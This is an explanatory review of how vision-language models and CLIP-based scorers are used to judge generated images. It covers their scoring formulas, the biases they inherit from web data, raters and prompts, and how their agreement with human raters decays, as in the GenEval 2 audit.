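# Vision-language models as automatic judges of generated images, and the biases they inherit

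## How a model scores an image, and where bias can enter

A text-to-image model, or generator, turns a written prompt into a picture. The direct way to find out whether the picture is good and matches the prompt is to ask people, but developers now give much of that work to a second pretrained model, the judge, which scores or ranks the generator's output. Most judges are vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together. Developers use their scores to rank generators on leaderboards, select images for training sets and guide generators during training, so a flaw in the judge can affect much more than a single score.

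Given the prompt "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", one generator returns an attractive, softly lit picture in which the pigs stand in a row and the sheep jumps over them. Another correctly shows three pigs in the air above a sheep, but the light is flat and one pig has a smeared hind leg. A person can tell the two apart in seconds, but testing generators can require hundreds of thousands of ratings. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test set from Tencent, contains 4,000 prompts. If twenty generators each drew four pictures per prompt, they would produce 320,000 pictures, and having three people rate each picture would take 960,000 ratings.

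For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited raters through a professional annotation company and needed two months to collect rankings for 8,878 prompts. For *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) ran one of the simplest judges on a single consumer graphics card at about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute. At that speed, it would score the 320,000 pictures in 80 minutes. Raters also disagree with one another. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that agreement among the three human raters per image in the ImagenHub benchmark was 0.4 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This level of agreement among people, called the human ceiling, is the standard against which a judge's agreement with them is measured.

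### Similarity in CLIP

The earliest of the four common kinds of judge rests on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP consists of two networks. One cuts an image into patches (a 7-by-7 grid in the version that Hessel and colleagues used) and turns it into a list of 512 numbers. The other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training pulled the two lists towards the same direction for an image and its own caption, and pushed them apart for mismatched pairs. The judge then needs only the cosine of the angle between the list for the text, c, and the list for the image, v:

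CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The maximum cuts the score off at zero. The factor 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4 and wanted to stretch them to roughly 0 to 1. The result can still exceed 1, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formal limits as 0 and 2.5. Many users leave the factor out. Ku and colleagues put the average for any decent generator between 0.25 and 0.35, and EvalScope's *Text-to-Image Evaluation*, the manual of a toolkit that bundles several judges, lists 0 to 0.3 as typical. Both ranges fit the cosine without the factor. The same picture can therefore score 0.30 in one paper and 0.75 in another. Ku and colleagues also doubt that a range as narrow as 0.25 to 0.35 is enough to tell a better generator from a worse one.

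Hessel and colleagues built the score to compare candidate captions for a fixed image. Developers of image generators used the same formula to compare images for a fixed prompt. This use places different demands on the score, which now has to reflect a generator's typical errors in counts, colours and who does what to whom.

For the two pictures of pigs, suppose the cosines are 0.33 for the wrong but attractive one and 0.32 for the correct one. (All numbers for the pigs are invented, here and below.) The scores are then 0.825 and 0.80, so the wrong picture wins narrowly. The example illustrates a real weakness. Lin, Pathak and colleagues, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, describe CLIP's text network as a "bag of words" that confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. Lin (2024), in *VQAScore*, attributes this to the training task, in which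 CLIP had to separate the right caption from a small set of unrelated ones. Recognising the main objects is usually enough for that. Word order hardly ever made a difference, so training did little to make the network encode it.

### Scorers fitted to human choices

CLIP's training data don't record which of two pictures a person would prefer. In 2023 three groups collected such preferences. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) set up a website where users typed a prompt, received two images, and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. The site then replaced the rejected image and the user chose again. They trained a scorer, PickScore, on 583,747 of these comparisons. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) paid contractors for 798,090 choices and trained HPSv2 on them. Xu and colleagues had each rater rank four to nine images for the same prompt,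 split the rankings into 136,892 pairs, and trained ImageReward on the pairs.

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's two networks and adjust their weights. For a prompt x and an image y, the score is the product of the two lists of numbers, multiplied by a learned scaling factor T:

s(x, y) = T × (text list of x · image list of y)

ImageReward starts from a different VLM, BLIP, which merges the features of text and image before a small network puts out a single number. The training signal is the same in all three. Given two images A and B for one prompt, the scorer's forecast that a rater picks A is

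P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

and the quantity that training makes small, the pairwise logistic loss, is

loss = −log P(chosen image beats rejected image)

Xu et al. write the loss in this form. Kirstain et al. and Wu et al. write it as a divergence between the rater's choice and the forecast, which gives the same expression whenever the rater picks a winner. For a tie, Kirstain et al. set the target to one half for each image.

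Suppose the attractive but wrong picture scores 21.9 and the correct one 21.1. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 69% that the rater chose the attractive one. If the rater did, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chose the correct one, the loss is 1.17, and training shifts the weights to narrow or reverse the gap. What a scorer rewards therefore depends on how often its raters chose an attractive image despite a wrong action. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often picked more attractive images than plain CLIP did, sometimes ones that followed the prompt less closely.

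This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two images for the same prompt, so adding five points to every image for that prompt leaves it unchanged. Training therefore determines which of two pictures of a pig scores higher, but not how a picture of a pig compares with a picture of a wedding. Average scores can still be used to compare generators tested on the same list of prompts, because any such shift affects them all equally. Applying a single cut-off to different prompts, or comparing scores between prompts about different countries, is less reliable.

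### Judges that answer questions

Instead of comparing lists of numbers, a judge can break the prompt into questions and check the picture against them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, do this in steps. A language model, GPT-3, receives the prompt along with 15 hand-worked examples. It extracts the prompt's elements (objects, numbers, colours, activities, positions and so on) and writes two questions for each: one for which a faithful picture gives the answer "yes", and one for which the element itself is the answer. A text-only model then answers the questions from the prompt, and the procedure discards those where the two models disagree. Finally a visual question-answering (VQA) model, which takes an image and a question and returns an answer, works through the remaining questions with the picture. The score is the share it gets right:

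TIFA = (number of answers that match the prompt) / (number of questions)

The pig prompt has six elements (pigs, three, pink, jumping, over, sheep), which yield twelve questions. For the attractive but wrong picture, the VQA model answers correctly on the animals, the number and the colour, but fails both questions about jumping pigs and both about which animals are above the others. The picture scores 8 out of 12, or 0.67. The correct picture scores 11 out of 12, or 0.92, because two of the pigs overlap and the model answers "two" when asked how many there are. The score depends a good deal on how the questions are worded. If GPT-3 had written "is an animal jumping?" instead of "are the pigs jumping?", the wrong picture would have gained a point.

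Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 of the questions that survived the filter, using prompts from their own benchmark, and only seven were unreasonable. Lin and colleagues found more problems with harder sentences. For a prompt in which someone talks happily on the phone while another person sits angrily, Davidsonian, a later method of the same type, produced the question "is the someone happy?".

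Lin and colleagues drop the decomposition. They put the whole prompt into one question and read off how probable the answer "Yes" is:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

A VQA model produces its answer by assigning a probability to every possible next word, so the judge can report one of these probabilities as the score. For the pigs, it might report 0.41 for the wrong picture and 0.86 for the correct one. This approach needs a model that lets users see its probabilities. Lin and colleagues got their best results from CLIP-FlanT5, a model they assembled themselves, in which the representation of the image can depend on the question and the representation of the question can depend on the image. In LLaVA-1.5, a popular open VLM at the time, the image tokens came before the question, so the question could not influence them.

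### General models prompted for a score and reasons

The most flexible kind of judge is a general-purpose VLM with written instructions. Ku and colleagues feed the prompt, the picture and a rating guide into the model in one pass and have it write out a rationale first and a score afterwards. They divide the rating into semantic consistency (does the picture match the conditions?) and perceptual quality (does it look natural, and is it free of distortions?), each with sub-scores from 0 to 10. The overall score takes the lowest sub-score on each side and then the geometric mean of the two:

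overall = √( min(consistency sub-scores) × min(quality sub-scores) )

Taking the minimum prevents high ratings elsewhere from offsetting one serious fault. When rating quality, the model receives the image without the prompt, because Ku and colleagues wanted to avoid confusing it.

Suppose the handsome wrong picture gets 3 for consistency, with a note that the sheep is doing the jumping, and 9 on both quality scores. Its overall score is √(3 × 9), or about 5.2. The correct picture gets 9 for consistency, 7 for naturalness and 4 for distortion because of the smeared leg. Using the lower quality score, its overall score is √(9 × 4) = 6.0. Averaging the two quality scores instead would raise it to 7.0 and widen its lead from 0.8 to 1.8 points, although the individual scores stay the same.

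| Judge (invented numbers) | Handsome, wrong action | Flat light, right action |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.825 | 0.80 |
| PickScore-type scorer | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| TIFA | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VQAScore | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| VIEScore | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Some VLMs can't follow scoring instructions reliably. Of the models Ku and colleagues tried, only GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaVA followed the instructions clearly, and BLIP-2 returned zero for everything. Even capable models tend to give the same few scores. Lin complains that most image-text pairs get scores such as 90, however well they match, and so prefers to use the probability of "Yes". Liang and colleagues saw the same clustering in 2026 with a rule-based scoring prompt, as many images scored 7 or 8 out of 10.

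### What developers do with the scores

The most visible use of these scores is to rank image generators. Wu and colleagues used HPSv2 to score 20 generators on 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four styles, and published the average scores in a ranked table.

Developers also use automatic judges to filter training data. According to Wu and colleagues, an aesthetic predictor trained on human ratings of photographs and generated images helped filter the training data for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. Kirstain and colleagues report that this predictor runs on top of CLIP.

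A third use is choosing the best of several outputs. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, combining five random starting points with 20 wordings, and used different scorers to select one. Human raters preferred PickScore's selection to CLIP's in 71.3% of cases, to the aesthetic predictor's in 85.1%, and to a random image from the plain prompt in 71.4%. Xu and colleagues picked the top image of 64. Lin describes gains from choosing the best of just three DALL-E 3 images, which requires no access to the generator's inner workings.

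The most consequential use of a judge is in training generators. A judge whose score trains or steers a generator is called a reward model. The generators here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward's score over 40 steps. All pictures scored low up to step 15, good ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the score separated good from bad quite reliably. Their method, reward feedback learning, stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished picture from there, scores it, and passes the gradient of the score back into the generator's weights. They mix in the generator's original training loss to prevent overfitting. The gradient doesn't separate the part of the score that reflects quality from the part that is the judge's error, so the generator moves towards both.

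### How far the practice has spread

Liang and colleagues list 16 earlier benchmarks for text-to-image models. By their count, ten use VLM-based metrics, one partly does and five do not. Four of those five test whether a generator can spell words inside a picture, which text-recognition software can check. The count of VLM-based benchmarks is slightly too high because it includes GenEval, whose official tool is an object detector called Mask2Former. GenEval's results have also drifted away from raters' judgments since then.

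Most newer benchmarks combine more than one kind of judge. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), with 2,440 prompts, automates its scoring because human evaluation is "prohibitively costly". *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) has a VLM write the test prompts as well as score the images. *WeGenBench* uses two judges to assess how well a picture matches its prompt. One is a VLM that answers nearly 18,000 yes-or-no questions, as in TIFA. The other is a Qwen-VL-type model that Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on reviews by human experts. It writes an evaluation, lists deductions by category and then gives a score from 1 to 10. For aesthetics, a VLM compares each picture with reference pictures of known quality.

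*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026), which tests a method for generators to improve themselves, gives a fair idea of current practice. It reports results on GenEval 2 from the benchmark's official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and from a second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. The second judge is useful because one of the generators tested, Qwen-Image-2512, belongs to the same model family as the official judge, and a judge may favour images from its own family. The study also reports PickScore, whose training images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other generators from 2023 or earlier. PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, are also still used in research on individual taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward for each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users who left the most comparisons, and holds back 50 comparisons from each user for testing.

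Developers of commercial generators use such judges too. Lin reports that Google DeepMind evaluated its Imagen 3 generator with VQAScore and found signs that a stronger underlying model, such as Gemini, would improve the metric further.

### Three kinds of error

A judge's score for a picture can miss the rating that people would give it in different ways, and the difference matters for what anyone can do about it. Write the score as a sum:

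score = quality + constant bias + error for the group shown + random error

Random error varies from image to image and averages out to zero. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* accidentally measured it by scoring identical versions of its generators twice, with the same random seeds and one image per prompt. Only rounding and batch size differed. The two benchmark scores agreed on average, but their difference had a spread of 1.81 points across 82 versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 3.35 points across 40 versions of FLUX.2-klein. A claimed improvement of two points from a single image per prompt could therefore be noise alone. The study averages four images per prompt for its final results.

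A constant bias shifts every score by the same amount, so a judge that scores every image half a point too high still ranks generators correctly. The bias matters only when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold.

Group-dependent error varies systematically with the people, culture or place in the picture. An invented example shows why the usual remedy works poorly on it. Raters would give pictures of Norwegian and Nepali kitchens the same average score, 7.0. The judge adds half a point to every score and also subtracts one point from every picture of a Nepali kitchen. Individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2.

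With four pictures from each country, the expected averages are 7.5 and 6.5, each with a standard error of 1.0. The gap between them is 1.0 with a standard error of 1.4, so it is too uncertain to support a conclusion. With 100 pictures from each, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.28, and with 10,000 it falls to 0.03, while the expected gap stays at 1.0. The larger sample reduces the random error but leaves the extra half point and the missing point unchanged, so it makes a false finding look certain.

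The effect on the four uses follows from the same numbers. Suppose two generators of equal quality are given the bare prompt "a kitchen". One always draws a Norwegian kitchen and averages 7.5. The other draws Nepali kitchens half the time and averages 7.0, so it ranks lower. If a developer keeps only training pictures that score at least 7, and the scores follow a bell curve, 60% of the Norwegian pictures pass and 40% of the Nepali ones. With a cutoff of 9, the shares are 23% and 11%, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to more than 2. Choosing the best of many outputs works like a strict filter. Training against the score favours Norwegian kitchens again at every update.

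Wu and colleagues show that larger samples make a generator's average score more stable. They split their prompts for each style into ten groups and measured how much the average varied between groups. With 800 prompts per style, the standard deviation was between 0.08 and 0.29. On DrawBench, an older list of 200 prompts, it was between 0.43 and 0.85, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring generators in their ranking. They rightly call the larger set statistically stable, but this stability doesn't show whether the scores are free of the other two errors. Neither does the consistency that Liang and colleagues get by running their fine-tuned judge at temperature zero. At that setting the model always outputs its most probable next word, so it gives the same score each time, whether or not that score is right.

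### Where bias can enter

Web data are the first source of bias, and probably the most far-reaching. CLIP's developers assembled its 400 million image-text pairs by running 500,000 search queries, consisting of common words, word pairs and names, and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. Anything people seldom photograph, caption or search for in those terms is therefore rare in the data. Hessel and colleagues warn that scores like theirs reflect the biases of the pretraining data, and they cite an earlier study in which CLIP sorted pictures of men into categories related to crime. Their own tests found a milder bias. Given a literal caption and a livelier one with personality, people found the livelier one more engaging in 65% of cases, while CLIPScore was higher for the literal one in 80%.

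Switching judges may not remove such a bias. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. CLIP-FlanT5 and LLaVA-1.5 answer questions in words, but they also take their image features from CLIP. Three of the four kinds of judge therefore include prominent models whose image encoders come from CLIP, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

Preference data add the tastes of particular people. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, so the 4,375 people behind their training set were people who liked to play with image generators in early 2023. Wu and colleagues paid 57 people, 37 of them between 25 and 35 years old, about 20 yuan an hour, and acknowledge that the data may carry these people's biases. In most of their data, only one rater ranked each group of images. Xu and colleagues drew their test prompts from raters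 who agreed more closely with the researchers, so the researchers' own taste helped define what counted as a correct prediction.

The prompts matter as much as the people who rate the images. ImageReward and HPSv2 both draw on DiffusionDB, a public collection of user prompts. About 15% of its prompts name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a portfolio site for digital artists. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove such style words before they generated images. They also found that more than a third of the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic come from prompts that recur over 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues give repeated prompts less weight in training for this reason.

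PickScore and HPSv2 both start from the same large version of CLIP, so running all three models on the same pictures can separate these two sources. A gap between groups that is already present in the original CLIP comes from pretraining, while one that appears only after fine-tuning points to the raters, their prompts or the procedure. The comparison needs few resources, but it is imperfect because the two teams also used different training settings.

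The scoring prompt is the third place bias can enter, and the easiest to overlook because it looks like plain instructions. Its wording affects even CLIP. Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" before every caption because it slightly raised agreement with people, though the phrase doesn't suit a watercolour. The effect can be large for general VLMs. When Ku and colleagues added one worked example to GPT-4o's instructions, which usually helps language models, its correlation with people on perceptual quality fell from 0.34 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues report that the scores from their rule-based prompt were highly sensitive to its wording, and that asking the model to describe strengths and weaknesses first led it to nitpick and invent faults. A rubric that mentions "natural lighting" or "a professional look" can also introduce a norm that fits some places and styles better than others.

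When a judge answers questions about an image, the choice of questions has a similar effect. In Liang and colleagues' checklist, about 33% of the questions concern the presence of people, animals and objects, 19% their attributes, 11% spatial and other relations, and 6% activities. The picture with the jumping sheep would score well on such a checklist because its faults all fall in the smaller categories. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can satisfy every item and still fail as a whole, and they use their second judge to catch such cases.

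The questions cover only what the prompt specifies. "A bride at her wedding" produces questions about a bride and a wedding, but none about her dress, her skin colour or the type of ceremony. The image generator has to choose all three, and it can earn full marks even if it draws the same white-gowned bride every time. The answers can then introduce errors that vary by group. If the VQA model was trained mostly on images of brides in white, it may answer "no" for a bride in a red sari. A tendency to answer "yes" would also distort the score. TIFA's procedure generates two questions for each element, one of which always has "yes" as its correct answer, so a model that answers "yes" to everything would give every picture the points for that question. The bias would be constant if it affected all pictures equally, but only tests on different groups can establish whether it does. Later audits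 by race, gender and income look for such differences.

### Two measures of agreement

Researchers usually summarise how well a judge matches raters with a single number. Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same items. It is −1 when one ranking reverses the other, 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn good picture scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

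In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, raters ranked six image generators from 1 to 6. ImageReward produced the same order, for a Spearman correlation of 1.00. CLIP ranked the same six 2, 4, 3, 1, 5 and 6. The differences in rank are 1, 2, 0, 3, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 14, and the formula 1 − 6 × 14 / (6 × 35) gives 0.60. With only six items, one generator that moves three places accounts for most of the drop from 1.00. ImageReward's perfect score is a little less impressive because the raters were the researchers themselves.

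Both measures depend only on order, so neither detects a constant bias. They can also miss errors that depend on the group. The judge that takes a point off every Nepali kitchen may still rank the kitchens within each country perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 1 for Nepal and for Norway. The error appears only when the test mixes the two countries, and even then it will barely change the overall result if Nepali kitchens make up one picture in fifty.

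## Agreement with human raters, and how it decays

Researchers usually justify using a judge by its agreement with human raters. They collect human ratings for a set of images, score the same images with the judge and report how often the two match. The images nearly always come from ordinary prompts about objects, colours, counts and everyday scenes.

### From the first tests to the newer ones

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested VLMs on three tasks: scoring an answer from 1 to 5, picking the better of two answers, and ranking a batch. Most of the answers were texts about images, such as captions and solutions to maths problems, so the results apply only indirectly to generated images. GPT-4V, the best judge, chose the same answer as the human annotators in 77% of pairs, excluding ties. Its scores matched theirs much less closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.49,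 where 1 is a perfect linear fit. Gemini gave most answers a score of about 4. The annotators were six of the paper's own authors.

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on images directly, giving them a prompt and two images, one of them verifiably better. CLIP-type scorers did better than open VLMs on text-image alignment (whether the picture matches the prompt) and on image quality. VLMs did better on safety and bias. With ties counted as errors, PickScore chose the right image in 58.8% of alignment pairs, while the open VLMs that scored one image at a time did so in 10% to 33%. On safety, GPT-4o was right in 100% of the pairs it didn't call a tie, compared with 42% for PickScore.

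The bias test in *MJ-BENCH* counts how often two pictures of people in the same occupation, but of different age, race or gender, get nearly the same score. A judge that gives almost everything the same score will therefore pass without being fair. LLaVA-1.5-7b had the best result, 83.7%, but on alignment it tied on more than half the pairs and was right on only 51% of the rest, which is about chance. Image order also affected InternVL, whose 55.3% on alignment is the average of 75.8% when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second.

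Newer results have changed the ranking. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), three professional annotators compared each pair of images from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. The table gives the share of 1,000 text-to-image pairs in which each judge chose the image the annotators preferred.

| Judge | Agreement with raters (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0 |
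| ImageReward | 54.0 |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 |
| VQAScore, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 |
| PickScore | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 |
| Agreement among the raters | 95.3 |

The strongest general VLMs are now well ahead of the specialised scorers. Size matters, though, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted directly as a judge, scored 50.4%, slightly below CLIPScore. GPT-4o leads PickScore by less than two points here and led it by less than three in *MJ-BENCH*, so the change since 2024 seems to come mostly from newer VLMs.

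The gap of more than 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the raters comes partly from how the team selected the pairs. Nine VLMs first judged each pair in both orders, and the team dropped pairs on which at least 90% of these verdicts agreed. This removed the easy cases and so lowered the judges' figures. After collecting the human ratings, the team also dropped pairs on which people disagreed or had no clear preference, which raised the human ceiling. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were among the nine VLMs but Gemini 3 Pro wasn't, which may make Gemini 3 Pro look slightly better.

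Agreement with raters also depends on what the judge is used for. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with raters on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators, the kind of comparison needed to rank generators. It agreed on only 70.4% of pairs from the same generator, the kind needed to choose the best of several outputs.

Studies from 2026 often report higher figures, usually for narrower questions. *TRACE-Bench* (2026) tests generators that combine several reference images. Its four judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, matched human answers to yes-or-no questions 85% to 88% of the time. On a similar task, *VIF-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between GPT-5 and human raters, close to the 0.80 among the raters themselves, though the sample has only 168 images. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash, with weaker agreement when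 the prompt calls for text in the image.

In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts that require knowledge of the world, such as how a convex lens bends light. It matched human answers on 94.5% of individual questions, but agreement fell to 88.1% on whether an image passed every question. Judging from the published figures, people answered "fail" to only about a fifth of the questions, so a judge that always answered "pass" would have scored 79% on individual questions. Gemini caught 80% of the errors that people had marked, which is the more useful number for anyone who wants to find faults.

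### What an agreement figure depends on

The same judge can agree well with human raters on one set of prompts and poorly on another. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues tested several scorers against five sets of human ratings. PickScore's Spearman correlation with the raters ranged from 0.11 to 0.70, and VQAScore's from 0.49 to 0.70. PickScore was ahead on one of the five sets and far behind on another. In the text-to-image part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), agreement was lowest on prompts from WISE, a test of world knowledge, at 47% to 66% depending on the judge.

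The rating method can also change which generator scores higher. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, had people rate the same generators in four ways. On one set of prompts, Muse beat Imagen when raters marked which words of the prompt the picture showed correctly, but Imagen won when they compared pictures side by side. The other two methods, a five-point scale and yes-or-no questions, showed no significant difference.

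A judge can agree with people while basing its choices on different attributes of the image. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) found that PickScore correlated with raters' overall choices at 0.50 and GPT-4o at 0.46. The raters' overall choice was related to every attribute in the study except whether the requested objects were present, which was strongly related to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall choice. Such a judge may agree with people less once most generators produce the requested objects and differ mainly in style.

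VLM judges can agree with one another much more than they agree with people. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), three VLMs and a group of annotators compared pairs of images by how strongly each image expressed a value. Measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the VLMs reached 0.55 with one another but only 0.12 to 0.30 with the human majority. People called the images about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, while the VLM majority did so in five. When people did pick an image, the VLMs usually picked the same one. The VLMs differed from people mainly by picking a winner when the difference was small.

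Swapping one strong judge for another can also change a leaderboard. When *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4, the top three generators remained the top three, but Seedream 4.0, GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 5.0 changed places below them. *GenPuzzle* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were significantly closer to human scores than those of GPT-5.5 or Qwen3-VL.

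### The GenEval audit

All these figures measure a judge's performance on the generators available at the time. The best-documented case of how agreement changes over time is GenEval, a 2023 benchmark used in many papers, including those that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, Janus and Qwen-Image. It has 553 short prompts that test objects, colours, counts and positions. Mask2Former finds and outlines the objects, CLIP identifies the colour inside each outline, and the objects' relative position is calculated from the boxes around them. At its release, GenEval matched human verdicts on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the raters were unanimous.

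Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *GenEval 2* with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. They made one image per prompt with each generator. For six generators, they made a second set from longer, rewritten prompts, which developers often use to get better pictures. Three people rated each image, giving 23,226 annotations. The raters judged separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether it was well made, so that a malformed dog wouldn't count as a missing dog. All three agreed on 85.1% of images, and the majority decided the rest.

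The results without rewriting are as follows.

| Generator | GenEval score (%) | Raters' score (%) | Raters minus GenEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
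| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

For the two oldest generators, the judge's scores were within about three points of the raters'. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, its score was 17.7 points below theirs. Kamath and colleagues call this loss of agreement benchmark drift, and point out that papers often present gains of two or three points on GenEval as progress. With rewritten prompts, raters gave the four newest generators between 94.8% and 96.7%, which left almost no room to improve, but the benchmark's scores of 80% to 87% made that room look much larger.

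The judge's detector, Mask2Former, learned its categories from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so it can mislabel objects that look different from the ones in those photographs. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew such a table and passed. Bagel drew a recognisable dining table that looked different, and the detector labelled it a bench. For "a toothbrush above a bus", Bagel correctly put a toothbrush in the sky, but COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms or hands, and the detector labelled this one a bird. The colour check has a related weakness, because the image region given to CLIP may include some of the background when an object has holes. The position rule can reject a suitcase correctly placed under a table because the two objects' boxes overlap too much.

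The error also changes the ranking of the generators. The judge scores Qwen-Image above Gemini, 81.4 to 75.4, while raters score Gemini higher, 93.1 to 92.4. The raters' gap is only about four pictures out of 553, so it is fairer to call the two tied. The reversal is clearer with Bagel, which the judge scores 3.4 points above Gemini and raters score 5.4 points (about 30 pictures) below it. Adding the same number of points to every generator's score would not fix the ranking, because Gemini needs almost 18 points to match the raters' score and Bagel needs nine.

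Part of the widening gap, however, would have appeared even if the judge had coped with the new pictures as well as with the old. Suppose a judge always rejects 15% of correct images and accepts 15% of wrong ones. If p is the share of images that are really correct, its expected score is

score = 0.85 × p + 0.15 × (1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.70 × p

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with p at 0.425, this gives 44.8%, the same as the published score. For Gemini it gives 80.2%, which is 13 points below the raters. The gap grows even though the judge's error rates stay fixed, because better generators produce more correct images for the judge to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones for it to accept. This simple model comes within five points of all eight scores in the table, and its error rate is close to the 17% disagreement found at GenEval's release. It can't explain why Bagel overtakes Gemini, because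 under fixed error rates the better generator always has the higher expected score. The change in order is therefore stronger evidence than the size of the gap that the judge handles some generators' pictures worse than others.

New kinds of generator don't always reduce a judge's agreement with human raters. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared an automatic evaluator with human labels on images from ordinary generators and from two faster types, Turbo and LCM. The evaluator got the colour right in 93.3% of cases for ordinary generators, 89.5% for Turbo and 90.7% for LCM. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the drop for Turbo could still be as large as 12 points, so with 300 images the check might have missed serious decay.

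Human raters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on language models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the monthly change seen in pairs of other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19. If raters of images become stricter in the same way, comparing ratings from 2023 with ratings from 2025 would mix up two kinds of drift. Kamath and colleagues largely avoid this problem by collecting new ratings for both old and new generators.

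### Scoring a prompt piece by piece

GenEval 2, the proposed replacement, has 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). The prompt "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: three, pink, pigs, jumping over and sheep. In the human ratings, the best generator got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, combines two earlier ones. Like TIFA, it asks a separate question about each part of the prompt, but fixed templates write the questions, so none of the atoms goes unchecked. Like VQAScore, it uses the probability the model gives to the right answer instead of a plain yes or no. For N atoms with probabilities P₁ to P_N, there are two scores:

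atom-level score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

prompt-level score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The atom-level score is an ordinary average of the probabilities. The prompt-level score is their geometric mean, which falls sharply when one probability is close to zero. This is appropriate because a picture with one wrong atom has failed the prompt. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, FLUX was given the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" and got both counts wrong. Its image scored 0.71 at the atom level and 0.01 at the prompt level.

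With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, the prompt-level version reached an AUROC of 94.5% against human verdicts, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Most of its lead over VQAScore came from images made with rewritten prompts. On the original prompts, it scored 94.2% and VQAScore 93.5%. With GPT-4o in place of Qwen3-VL, VQAScore was slightly ahead, at 91.2% to 90.6%.

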